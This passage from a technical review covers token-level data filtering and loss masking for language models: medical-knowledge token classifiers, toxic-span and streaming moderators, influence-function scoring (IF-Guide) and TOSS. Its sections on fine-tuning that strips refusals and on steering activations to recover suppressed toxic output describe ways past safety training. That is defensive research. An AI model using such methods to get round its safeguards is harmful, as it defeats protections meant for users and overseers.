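DFT made the model more accurate but its answers less varied, so the number of questions it solved in at least one attempt fell below the level before fine-tuning. PriFT avoided this. On code problems, equal weighting lowered the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 51.8 to 43.9, while PriFT-prob raised it to 55.3. The comparisons did not include Rho-1's method, Token Cleaning or ssToken.

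One of Wang and colleagues' own tests casts doubt on their explanation. On medical questions, training on every token gave 33.4% accuracy, and weighting tokens by pretrained probability gave 35.8%. Training on only the half of the tokens with the highest pretrained probability gave 30.6%, while training on only the lowest half gave 35.7%. If unlikely tokens were mainly harmful, the lowest half should have done worse than the highest half. The highest half probably contains many tokens the model already predicts well, while the lowest half includes the useful tokens along with some harmful ones.

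Weights from a stronger model were not reliably better here either. For a general model, weights from a maths-trained model were slightly better than its own, but weights from a larger maths model did not improve a smaller one. Computing the weights takes one extra pass over the data, which adds about a third to the computation for one epoch (one full pass of training) and about a sixth for two epochs.

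### BRIDGE: a token's value depends on what else is kept

All these methods score each answer token with the prompt intact. Some developers also shorten prompts to save computation, but which prompt tokens to keep depends on which answer tokens count toward the loss, and vice versa. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* presents BRIDGE, a method that selects both together. Suppose a prompt states that x = 3 and y = 5, and the answer contains the lines "x² = 9" and "2y = 10". Training on only the first line requires keeping x = 3 in the prompt, while training on only the second requires keeping y = 5. Deleting x = 3 also makes the first line much less useful to train on, because the model can no longer derive it from the prompt. BRIDGE deletes the prompt tokens it doesn't select, but it leaves unselected answer tokens in the input and masks them from the loss.

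BRIDGE first fine-tunes a temporary model and computes the gradient of its loss on a separate validation set for the target task. An answer token gets a high value $a_j$ if training on it would move the model in a direction that lowers this loss. BRIDGE then passes that value back to the prompt: the value that answer token $j$ gives to prompt token $i$ is $A_{ji}a_j$, where $A_{ji}$ is how much attention token $j$ pays to token $i$. The score of a prompt token is the sum over the answer tokens kept so far:

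$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j\,\text{kept}} A_{ji}\,a_j$$

In an invented example, the answer token "9" has value 1.0 and puts 0.6 of its attention on the prompt token "3" and 0.1 on the prompt token "5". The answer token "10" has value 0.8 and puts 0.1 on "3" and 0.5 on "5". Each prompt token's score is the sum, over the answer tokens kept, of the answer token's value times its attention to that prompt token. With both answer tokens kept, "3" scores 0.68 and "5" scores 0.50, so a prompt with room for only one of them keeps "3". If the loss counts only "10", "3" scores 0.08 and "5" scores 0.40, so the prompt keeps "5" instead. BRIDGE chooses prompt tokens given the answer tokens, then answer tokens given the prompt tokens, and does this for four rounds. It then adjusts the answer selection to favor whole expressions, reasoning steps or code statements, and trains the original pretrained model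 on the result.

The paper proves that choosing the prompt tokens once, based on the full answer, is safe if and only if every chosen token scores at least as high as every rejected one for every set of answer tokens of the planned size. The example fails this condition if the loss keeps only the answer token "10", because the rejected token "5" then scores 0.32 higher than a chosen one.

The gain from choosing jointly grew as the researchers kept fewer tokens. On the MATH benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, BRIDGE beat independent selection by 0.34 points when both sides kept 90% of tokens, 0.92 points at 75% and 1.66 points at 50%. Scores on this benchmark varied by about half a point between repeated runs in the main experiments, so the 0.34-point gain could be due to chance.

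The experiments that produced the Llama result for Rho-1's method in the previous section also tested Token Cleaning and ssToken. The researchers fine-tuned three models on maths problems, repeated each run with three random seeds, and averaged the MATH score with a score for general ability.

| Method | Llama 3.2, 3B | Gemma 3, 4B | Qwen 3.5, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 28.71 | 33.70 | 54.88 |
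| Rho-1's method | 29.79 | 36.51 | 53.46 |
| Token Cleaning | 29.68 | 35.83 | 53.48 |
| ssToken | 29.36 | 36.48 | 54.01 |
| BRIDGE | 31.31 | 38.08 | 55.65 |

Token Cleaning did not clearly beat Rho-1's method on any of the three models, and ssToken clearly beat it only on Qwen. On Qwen, all three methods did worse than training on every token, including on MATH. On Llama, Token Cleaning and ssToken, like Rho-1's method, preserved general ability but lost accuracy on MATH, where even BRIDGE was 0.7 points below training on every token.

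ssToken's attention score also looks weak in this light. The researchers compared rankings based on attention alone with rankings from a more direct calculation of each token's value, and found almost no correlation. Multiplying attention by $a_j$ raised the correlation above 0.9. Their measure of value is not the same as Qin and colleagues', so attention to the prompt may still help in other ways.

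BRIDGE needs a validation set for the target task, and it takes more computation than it saves in a single training run. Shorter prompts cut the final training run on the Llama model from 2.29 to 2.14 GPU-hours, but the temporary model and the scoring added 1.45 GPU-hours. A developer would have to reuse the same selection for about ten such runs to break even.

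## Classifiers that label harmful tokens and spans

Developers who want to mask harmful tokens need a classifier to find them, and training one requires labeled examples. Labeled tokens are scarce, whereas labeled documents are plentiful because a language model can judge a page in one reading or write new pages on request. Many words also have no fixed label. For example, "virus" can be a medical or a computing term, and the context that shows which may come later in the text.

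### Token labels from a sparse autoencoder

Rathi and Radford needed token labels for medicine, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They defined medicine mostly by the topics in the exam questions they later used to test their models. Their definition includes diagnoses, treatments, human physiology and virology, but excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare.

They took the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of recognizable features. At each token, a layer of the language model computes a list of numbers $h$. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, write the autoencoder's two steps as

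$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The first step turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number for each feature. The function $\sigma$ typically sets weak values to zero. The second step computes an approximation of $h$ from $z$. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ so that the approximation is accurate while few features are active at once. As a result, a feature often responds to one kind of content, such as mentions of a disease.

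Rathi and Radford used a ready-made autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. It has about 16,000 features. They labeled tokens in four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of what each feature responds to.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. Rathi and Radford dropped features whose descriptions fitted them poorly, which left 600 medical features.
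3. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are at least four standard deviations above their average activity on it.
4. A token next to a medical token also counts as medical if any of the 600 features is active on it at all. This step repeats until no more labels change.

Step 3 requires two features because a single one can be misleading. Some features have descriptions as broad as "references to health and medical information" and may also respond to biochemistry. Others have descriptions as narrow as research data on one drug. Step 4 labels whole phrases because Rathi and Radford want the classifier to flag all of "insert the catheter", not only "catheter". The counts below are invented to show how the label spreads.

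| Token | Medical features far above average | Medical features active at all | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 0 | Not medical |
| insert | 1 | 2 | Medical, second round of step 4 |
| the | 0 | 1 | Medical, first round of step 4 |
| catheter | 3 | 4 | Medical, step 3 |
| slowly | 0 | 0 | Not medical |

Rathi and Radford chose the thresholds mostly by inspecting the results, and they acknowledge that the labels contain systematic mistakes.

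### A small classifier that reads in both directions

Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute. Earlier research had also found that autoencoder features are worse at detecting a known concept than simple classifiers trained for it. Rathi and Radford therefore used the autoencoder only to label training data for a classifier that takes less compute to run. They sampled 8.2 million training tokens, half of them medical, from 128,000 documents. About three quarters of the documents were academic texts, and the rest were web pages.

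The classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations at a token, using learned weights, and converts it to a probability. Rathi and Radford trained only the probe, not the underlying language models, because a probe is less likely to fit accidental patterns in noisy labels. The probe uses activations from two models, one that reads left to right and one that reads right to left. The right-to-left model provides context from later words, such as "ward" or "network", which distinguish the meanings of "virus" in "The virus spread through the ward" and "The virus spread through the network".

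Rathi and Radford tried the probe on several models. They measured F1 on 1.64 million validation tokens from the same mix of sources as the training data, and on 0.82 million test tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

| Model under the probe | Parameters | F1, validation | F1, web test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model | 395 million | 0.794 | 0.812 |
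| RoBERTa-style model, trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two-direction pair, trained on FineWeb-Edu | 2 × 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Two-direction pair, half its text from PubMed | 2 × 61 million | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger two-direction pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Final two-direction pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Rathi and Radford conclude that small models trained for the task beat large general ones. The pair with 122 million parameters in total supports this because it beat ModernBERT-large with less than a third of the parameters. The final pair has about 448 million, more than ModernBERT-large. The pairs also had an advantage on the test because they had trained on the same collection of web pages that the test documents came from. Adding medical papers from PubMed helped slightly on the validation set, which is mostly academic, but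 not on web pages.

The table does not show how much reading in both directions helps, because ModernBERT and RoBERTa use the text on both sides of a token and the table has no probe on a left-to-right model alone. Rathi and Radford fit such probes to the language models they had pretrained, but on a quarter as many tokens, so those results do not isolate the effect of direction either.

All these scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels. Rathi and Radford hope that the probe learns the general pattern and ignores the labels' mistakes, in which case a better probe would disagree with some of the labels. The scores probably also overstate precision on a real corpus. The final classifier's accuracy of 89% and F1 of 0.894 suggest that about half of the tested tokens were medical. If only 100 tokens in 1,000 were medical and the classifier were wrong on 11% of each kind, it would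 flag 89 medical tokens and 99 others, a precision of 47%. Many of the 99 would probably be near misses, such as terms from biochemistry.

### Comparing token and document classifiers

Rathi and Radford trained a document classifier on the same 128,000 documents, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 0.922 on validation data and 0.941 on test data, higher than the token classifier. The two results are not comparable, because classifying documents is an easier task and the labels come from a different source.

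The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but the autoencoder labeled only half of the tokens in those documents medical. Dropping those documents would discard about one other token for each medical one. The token classifier flagged no tokens as medical in about 23% of documents, up to a tenth of tokens in 40%, and more than a tenth in 37%. At least 59% of all documents would therefore pass the document filter despite containing flagged tokens, although some of those flags are surely mistakes.

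Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reused the token pipeline in *DETER* but required three active features per medical token instead of two. They built their own document classifier, starting with labels from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They instructed the model to assign each document one of five subjects based on what it was about, not its vocabulary. On 300 hand-labeled documents, the model's labels had an F1 of 0.89.

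The document classifier trained on these labels ranked documents well. Given a random medical document and a random other one, it scored the medical one higher about 98% of the time. Its F1 was still only 0.78. Glarou and Jaggi measured how it performed at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the top 5% of the corpus | 51% | 94% |
| Maximizes F1 | 85% | not given |
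| Flags the top 20% of the corpus | 99% | 45% |

The first and last rows both imply that about 9% of the corpus is medical, if medical documents are about as long as others. Rathi and Radford's document classifier found twice that share in the same kind of web text. One likely reason for the difference is that Glarou and Jaggi's five subjects included veterinary medicine and two kinds of biology, which drew borderline pages away from the medical group. How developers define a subject can therefore change the amount of flagged text more than a better classifier would.

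### Labels from sentences, documents and weaker models

The autoencoder method needs a model with clear features for the subject, and a small open model may have none for a narrow and dangerous specialty. Rathi and Radford therefore tested whether coarser labels would work. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, gave every token the label of its sentence or document, and trained probes on the smallest two-direction pair.

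These probes predicted the autoencoder's token labels only slightly worse than a probe trained on token labels did. Filtering pretraining text with them was also slightly less effective, and the gap grew with the size of the language model.

Training the probe on document-level labels works even though many of the token labels are wrong, because the errors are spread over common words. "The" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so the probe gets no consistent signal to flag it, whereas "catheter" appears almost only in medical ones. One label per document was nearly enough, which weakens the argument that token filtering takes far more annotation than document filtering. Document-level labels may work less well for a subject that shares its vocabulary with harmless text.

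Labels can also be bad because the model that made them is weak. Rathi and Radford simulated this with a pair of language models, one for each reading direction, each with 13 million parameters. They trained a probe on this pair using some of the labeled data, used it to label the other half of the training set, and trained a probe on the 224-million-parameter pair with those labels. They did this for tokens and for documents.

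The strong token probe did better on the test than the weak probe that taught it, but the strong document probe was consistently worse than its teacher. This may be because half of the training set is about 64,000 documents but four million tokens, so the document probe has far fewer examples over which to average out its teacher's mistakes. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation.

The result matters for developers of the largest models because a method that improves on its own labels can work with a smaller gap in capability between the annotator and the model being trained. In these experiments, the annotators were much more capable than the trained models, but Rathi and Radford expect that gap to shrink as the trained models grow.

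### Scoring sentences, words and toxic spans

Wang and colleagues, who mixed toxic Reddit posts into OLMo's training, used a much cheaper scorer. It is a FastText classifier, of the kind that Chen and colleagues tried on weapons text, and the makers of OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, had already used it to filter toxic text. It scores a sentence from 0 to 1, and every token takes the score of its sentence. Wang and colleagues sorted the posts' tokens into three groups:

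| Group | Sentence score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | Below 0.0001 | 97 million |
| Possibly toxic | Between the two cut-offs | 81 million |
| Definitely toxic | Above 0.99 | 34 million |

All of these posts had failed Dolma's filter, yet 46% of their tokens were in sentences that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless, and 16% were in sentences it scored as definitely toxic. Scoring by sentence recovers a lot of text but is still coarse. If the sentence "That idiot stole my bike" scores above the cut-off, the mask covers all five words, including "stole", which a model could have learned to predict after an insult. Wang and colleagues say their method works with any classifier and encourage others to try more accurate ones.

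Toxic span detection tries to mark only the offending words in a text. For the SemEval-2021 Task 5 competition, raters marked the toxic parts of online comments, and a span counted if most raters agreed on it. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023) reports that the winning system reached an F1 of 70.83% and the runner-up 70.77%. The competition scored systems character by character, according to *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023). If the raters marked "idiot" and a system marked "That idiot", it found all five toxic characters but also marked five others, including the space, for a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%.

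Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the human labels. *You Only Prompt Once* (2023) lists cases where the raters included harmless words in a span or missed an insult, such as marking "stupid" but not "idiots". A detector that correctly marks both words then gets a lower score. Many systems also decide first whether a comment is toxic at all, so they mark nothing in a toxic comment that they misclassify as non-toxic.

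In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), SpanBERT, an older and much smaller model, marked toxic spans better than several large language models, though GPT-4o came close. When models reasoned at length before answering, they usually marked more words, which raised recall and lowered precision. Newer models may do better.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tried two ways of labeling harmful words in chatbot answers. They first compared how likely each word was under an uncensored model and under a safety-trained version of the same model, then asked a strong language model to point out the harmful words. They checked both sets of labels by hand and found neither good enough. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* uses a comparison related to the first method, between one model fine-tuned to be harmful and another fine-tuned to be useful. The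 first method's failure is a reason for caution about this approach, although Li, Sheng and colleagues did not test it.

Li and colleagues used a language model to label each sentence as harmful or harmless, then counted every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. In "That idiot stole my bike", this rule flags "idiot", "stole" and "bike". They acknowledge that the rule is crude, but it gave them 29,000 labeled answers. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46% of sentences and 33% of words were harmful, so dropping those answers whole would discard about two harmless words for each harmful one.

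### Moderation models that score each token

Moderation models, which check what a chatbot's users read, have also come to need token labels. Many of them judge an answer only when it is complete, after the user has already seen it. Streaming moderators score every token as the chatbot produces it and can stop an answer partway. Unlike a pretraining filter, they cannot read ahead, so they have to judge a word like "virus" by what came before it.

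Li and colleagues trained such a moderator on their labels. It stops an answer once it has flagged a chosen number of tokens. Stopping at the first flagged token gave a precision of about 0.84 and a recall of 0.99, and waiting for ten raised precision to 0.98 and lowered recall to 0.91. On average it needed only the first 18% of an answer. These figures measure whether it judged whole answers correctly, so they are weak evidence of its accuracy on single tokens. A loss mask acts on every flagged token, so it can't use a ten-token threshold to raise precision.

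The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming moderator that labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial. Its developers derived token labels from labels for whole answers by generating continuations from points within an answer and having a judge model assess the text. They added the controversial label because datasets disagree about what counts as harmful. For the version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete text, counting controversial prompts as unsafe gave an F1 of 90.9 on one benchmark and 67.9 on another, while counting them as safe gave 75.3 and 80.2 on the same benchmarks.

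Fang and colleagues argue that training on token labels makes moderators too sensitive to single keywords. They had people mark the harmful tokens in 300 answers, then compared these marks with where each moderator first flagged the answer. Both Qwen3Guard and the moderator from Li and colleagues tended to flag answers before any harmful token appeared. Early flags may be useful for live moderation, but a loss mask based on them would include harmless words.

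Their own method, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. Like Rathi and Radford, they use the features of a sparse autoencoder, but they select features by how well they separate whole safe conversations from unsafe ones. For each conversation they take the highest activation $z_j$ of feature $j$ on any token, and compute

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

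where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the unsafe or the safe conversations. They keep the top 32 features or so. A token's risk is the sum of these features' activations, each multiplied by its $s_j$. This avoids having a language model interpret each feature, but a feature can separate the two groups without representing harm, for instance if it responds to a style of writing that is common in unsafe examples.

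On chatbot answers, NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 over three benchmarks, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming moderator trained on token labels. All of that advantage came from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the other moderator scored 63.7. NExT-Guard was about level on another benchmark and 3.4 points behind on the third.

Other developers have moved away from token labels. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, presents a moderator that reads the chatbot's internal activity and produces a score at every token. Its training labels cover segments of text and apply only to positions near the end of each segment, because token labels are expensive and harm often has to be judged over a stretch of text. This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that coarse labels can train a good token classifier. PGuard increased the response time of a 122-billion-parameter model by 0.8% to 2.3%. *SentGuard*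 (2026) goes further and scores whole sentences, on the grounds that token-level decisions are unstable and cause many false alarms.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a moderator to forecast whether an answer will turn out unsafe, with targets averaged over continuations from four models. The forecast can be high on a harmless opening such as "Here is a step-by-step guide", so using it for a loss mask would stop a model from learning ordinary phrases that happen to come before harmful ones.

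### Text about a subject and text that teaches an ability

Rathi and Radford wanted to remove tokens that make a model better at medicine, but they trained their classifier to judge whether a token is related to medical knowledge. These criteria often select the same tokens, and for medicine they agreed closely enough that models trained on the filtered text scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. But a news story that mentions a patient's pneumonia contains medical tokens and teaches almost nothing about treating it. A model can also learn to understand a drug trial better from a statistics textbook that explains how to compare two groups, even though that explanation contains no medical tokens.

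Errors of the second kind matter more when the knowledge is dangerous, because even a perfectly accurate classifier would not flag the tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can develop unsafe abilities from text that passed the filters. It also points to unsafe abilities that overlap with useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. An explanation of a software flaw helps people repair it as much as exploit it, so no choice of tokens separates the two uses.

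The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors, a distinction similar to the one O'Brien and colleagues suggested. A token classifier can learn the recognizable vocabulary of a subject such as virology, but deception has no such vocabulary, and the sentences that teach a model to deceive users may look like any other dialogue.

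Rathi and Radford suggest selecting training data by its estimated influence on an ability instead of by its subject. This could flag the statistics textbook without flagging the news story, but it would require estimating what the model learned from each token.

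## Tracing harmful behavior back to individual tokens

Attribution methods, unlike classifiers, score a token by how training on it changes the model's behavior on a chosen test. Most use gradients.

### Comparing two gradients

An early version of the idea comes from machine translation, where training data collected from the web contains many errors. *Gradient-guided Loss Masking for Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Bapna and colleagues, 2021) used a few thousand trusted translations to find words that a model should not learn from. At each training step, the method computes the gradient of the loss on some trusted sentences and takes its dot product with the gradient of each training word's loss. If the dot product is negative, a small training step on the word would raise the loss on the trusted sentences, so the method masks the word.

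The mask was applied only during the last fifth of training, and it took two extra backward passes per step. For English to Chinese, the BLEU score was 33.0 with ordinary training, 34.2 with sentence masking and 35.0 with word masking. Word masking also beat sentence masking for German and French, by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The trusted sentences came from news, but word masking also helped with transcribed talks in all three languages. Sentence masking did slightly better on the French talks. The most frequently masked words tended to be numbers and symbols, and one example was a punctuation mark with no counterpart in the original sentence.

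### The influence of a training token

A plain dot product takes no account of the rest of the training data. Influence functions do. They estimate the effect of counting a single token $i$ slightly more as

$$I_i = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Here $f$ measures the test behavior, usually as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to some answer, such as an insult in reply to a certain prompt, and $\nabla f$ is its gradient. The last term is the gradient of the token's loss, and the minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against that gradient. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks a token's effect on parameters that the other data strongly constrain.

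Suppose a model has two parameters, and raising either one makes an insult more likely at the same rate, so $\nabla f = (1, 1)$. The training loss bends ten times more sharply along the first parameter, so $H$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Token | Gradient of its loss | Score without curvature | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | (−2, −3) | 5 | 3.2 |
| the | (−4, 0) | 4 | 0.4 |

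"The" scores almost as high as "idiot" without the curvature but far lower than "idiot" with it, because "the" affects only a parameter that the other data holds nearly fixed.

The exact formula is infeasible to compute for a real model. The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters would need $10^{18}$ entries, and the work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of its size. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs a few million numbers instead of a trillion. The product of $\nabla f$ and the inverse matrix also has to be computed only once per test. The remaining step is to compute a gradient for every training token, which takes about as much computation as training on the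 text.

A document's loss is the sum of its token losses, so its influence splits exactly into one score per token. Each score measures the effect of learning to predict that token. The scores of later tokens include any effect it has as context.

### Why influence functions missed toxic documents

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried using ordinary influence functions to filter out whole documents. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web pages. The model's own output was too rarely toxic and too uniform to serve as the test behavior, so they took prompts and completions from RealToxicityPrompts, a public benchmark, and kept the pairs whose completions the classifier Detoxify rated toxic. They averaged the gradients of these examples, scored every document's influence on them, removed the most influential documents and retrained the model from scratch.

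Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third but raised perplexity on held-out web text by 21%. Many influential documents were full of common tokens such as "the" and punctuation marks, which probably help a model write any text, toxic or not. Scoring whole documents also caused the usual problems with documents that mix toxic and harmless text.

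### How IF-Guide chooses and penalizes tokens

IF-Guide, the method Coalson and colleagues built in response, scores single tokens and subtracts the influence on harmless text:

$$S_i = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top \tilde H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

The two $\bar g$ terms are average gradients over toxic and over harmless completions, and $\tilde H$ is the EK-FAC approximation. A token that makes all text more likely has about the same influence on both kinds of completion, so its score stays near zero.

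Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens still worked badly. Grosse and colleagues had found that documents with only a few scattered high scores were often irrelevant to the behavior, so IF-Guide favors documents where high scores cluster:

1. Set a threshold that 1% of all tokens exceed.
2. Rank the documents by the harmonic mean of two numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: how many of their tokens exceed the threshold, and the sum of those tokens' scores.
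3. Go down the ranking and select every token above the threshold, plus one neighbor on each side.
4. Stop when the selection reaches 2% of the corpus, which here was 20 million tokens.

Only 10 million tokens exceed the threshold, so at least half of the 20 million selected tokens must be neighbors that did not score high themselves. With a 410-million-parameter model, 43% of prompts led to toxic text when the selection included no neighbors, 9% when it included one on each side, and 45% when it included two on each side. Coalson and colleagues suspect that including two on each side brings in too much harmless text. The 20-million-token limit may also contribute, since a wider window reaches it in fewer documents.

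During training, the loss on the selected tokens counts with the opposite sign:

$$L = \sum_{i \notin T} \ell_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in T} \ell_i$$

At the recommended $\lambda = 1$, each token in the selected set $T$ has a weight of −1, so training lowers its probability. At higher values of $\lambda$, training broke down, and the models tended to repeat the same tokens endlessly.

### What IF-Guide gained and lost

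Coalson and colleagues trained four models from scratch, with 160 million to about a billion parameters, for four passes each over the billion tokens. They gave each model up to 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts not used for scoring, generated 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens per prompt, and rated them with Detoxify. The toxicity column below is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The last column is accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage.

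| Pythia-1B | Prompts that drew toxic text (%) | Perplexity on clean web text | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 59.1 | 18.7 | 50.9 |
| Dropping documents with banned words | 44.8 | 18.5 | 49.8 |
| Dropping documents rated toxic by Detoxify | 35.7 | 18.6 | 49.1 |
| DPO | 43.3 | 19.1 | 54.4 |
| RAD | 13.8 | not given | 52.2 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5 | 22.2 | 46.4 |
| IF-Guide with RAD | 2.0 | not given | 47.4 |

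DPO fine-tunes a trained model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. RAD leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model to steer the choice of each next token, which slows generation. IF-Guide reduced the toxic share by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4 across the four models.

Perplexity rose by only one or two points in the smaller models, which understates the loss of fluency. The defended Pythia-1B had a worse perplexity than an undefended model with 410 million parameters, which scored 20.8. The Llama model of similar size went from 17.8 to 23.0. Coalson and colleagues attribute the damage to the small training corpus and expect less of it with more data, but they did not test this.

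Fine-tuning an existing model with the penalty did much less harm, raising perplexity by at most 6.5%. It cut the toxic share by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8, including in Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters. About 400 million tokens were enough for most of the effect.

The penalty's effect inside the model is less clear. Coalson and colleagues found that toxic words became likely in the middle layers of an undefended Pythia-1B, but not in those of the IF-Guide version. They also computed the direction in the final layer's activity that separates toxic prompts from others. When they pushed the IF-Guide model's activity backwards along this direction, it produced toxic text for every test prompt. They conclude that the model had learned to suppress toxicity, which suggests that it could still write toxic text.

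### TOSS: a token's loss under a harmful model

Fine-tuning a chatbot on customers' data can make it stop refusing harmful requests, sometimes even when the data look harmless. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* presents TOSS, a method for this kind of fine-tuning. To find the tokens responsible, the paper compares a fine-tuned model with the safe model it started from and with a copy fine-tuned on harmful answers. At each position in an answer, the paper measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved away from the safe model's and toward the harmful copy's. The shift is strongest in the first few tokens, where an opening that agrees to help replaces a refusal such as "I cannot assist you."

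Masking the first five tokens of every answer made the model safer on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. It also made the model worse at ordinary tasks, because the opening tokens often contain the answer itself, such as the letter in a multiple-choice question. Some later tokens had shifted strongly too, including "crime" and words that looked harmless.

TOSS therefore scores every answer token with two fine-tuned copies of the chatbot, one trained on harmful answers and the other on good answers to ordinary tasks:

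$$S_i = \ell_i^{\text{useful}} - \ell_i^{\text{harmful}}$$

TOSS gives a high score to tokens that the harmful copy predicts much better, then ranks all answer tokens in the dataset together and masks the top 10%. The formula resembles the score Token Cleaning uses for answer quality and the canary-model score Anthropic used on whole documents.

It is also closely related to influence. Suppose each copy were a single small training step of size $\eta$ away from the same model. Then

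$$\ell_i^{\text{useful}} - \ell_i^{\text{harmful}} \approx \eta\,(\nabla L_{\text{harmful}} - \nabla L_{\text{useful}})^\top \nabla \ell_i$$

where the two $L$ terms are the losses on the copies' training sets. This is IF-Guide's score without the curvature matrix, because the gradient of a log probability is minus the gradient of the loss. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the match is only rough, but it explains how a difference of two losses can stand in for a gradient computed for every token.

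### TOSS against defenses that drop whole examples

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o then compared each defended model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on every token. The table gives the share of comparisons the defended model won, so 50% means no improvement.

| Method | Anthropic's safety test (%) | HEx-PHI (%) | Ordinary tasks (%) |
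|---|---|---|---|
| Masking random tokens | 52.5 | 65.0 | 48.0 |
| DSIR, drops whole examples | 67.4 | 60.8 | 53.8 |
| SEAL, drops whole examples | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 |
| TOSS | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9 | 93.8 | 68.9 |

TOSS-Pro adds the examples containing the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful copy's training set, retrains that copy and scores the tokens again. TOSS did much better than two variants, one that averaged the scores over each example and dropped whole examples, and one that masked the same share of every answer.

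The comparison disadvantages the older methods more than it appears to, because every method discarded 10% of the data while about 20% of the examples were harmful. Even a perfect example filter would have left in about half of the harmful ones. However, the researchers report that TOSS also beat SEAL at every other discard rate they tried. On HEx-PHI, SEAL won 69% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 65% for random masking.

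The win rates also don't measure how unsafe the models remained. In a separate test, where the fine-tuning data included examples about privacy but the harmful copy was trained on none, TOSS lowered the rate of successful attacks on HEx-PHI from 88% to 53%. These rates come from a keyword count, which may miss unusually worded refusals. On a dataset without openly harmful examples, TOSS beat SEAL on ordinary tasks (60.6% vs. 52.4%) but matched it on HEx-PHI.

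### Cost compared with classifiers

A classifier needs only a forward pass over the text, while a gradient score also needs a backward pass, which takes more compute. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on one H100 GPU. Coalson and colleagues cut this to 7.5 hours by using larger batches, lower numerical precision and a small stand-in, Pythia-160M, for the model they wanted to train. At that speed, a trillion tokens would take about 7,500 GPU-hours, which a large developer could easily afford. Coalson and colleagues still consider influence estimation too compute-intensive for the largest models and corpora. A stand-in avoids much of that compute, but their largest test of one used a 1-billion-parameter model to choose tokens for a 12-billion-parameter model, and the gap in size would be far wider at a frontier lab.

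Scoring whole examples is much faster. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100s. They dropped the curvature matrix, used only the last four blocks of a model with 600 million parameters, and compressed the gradients. Because they kept the compressed gradients, checking for another behavior, such as flattery, requires gradients only for the new test examples, whereas a classifier would have to be run over the whole dataset again.

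TOSS avoids computing gradients for individual tokens, but it needs two fine-tuned copies of the model and a pass through each. Reusing one token selection for two smaller Llama models with the same tokenizer reduced the computation. TOSS still beat the other defenses on those models, but by a smaller margin.

### Dependence on the chosen test

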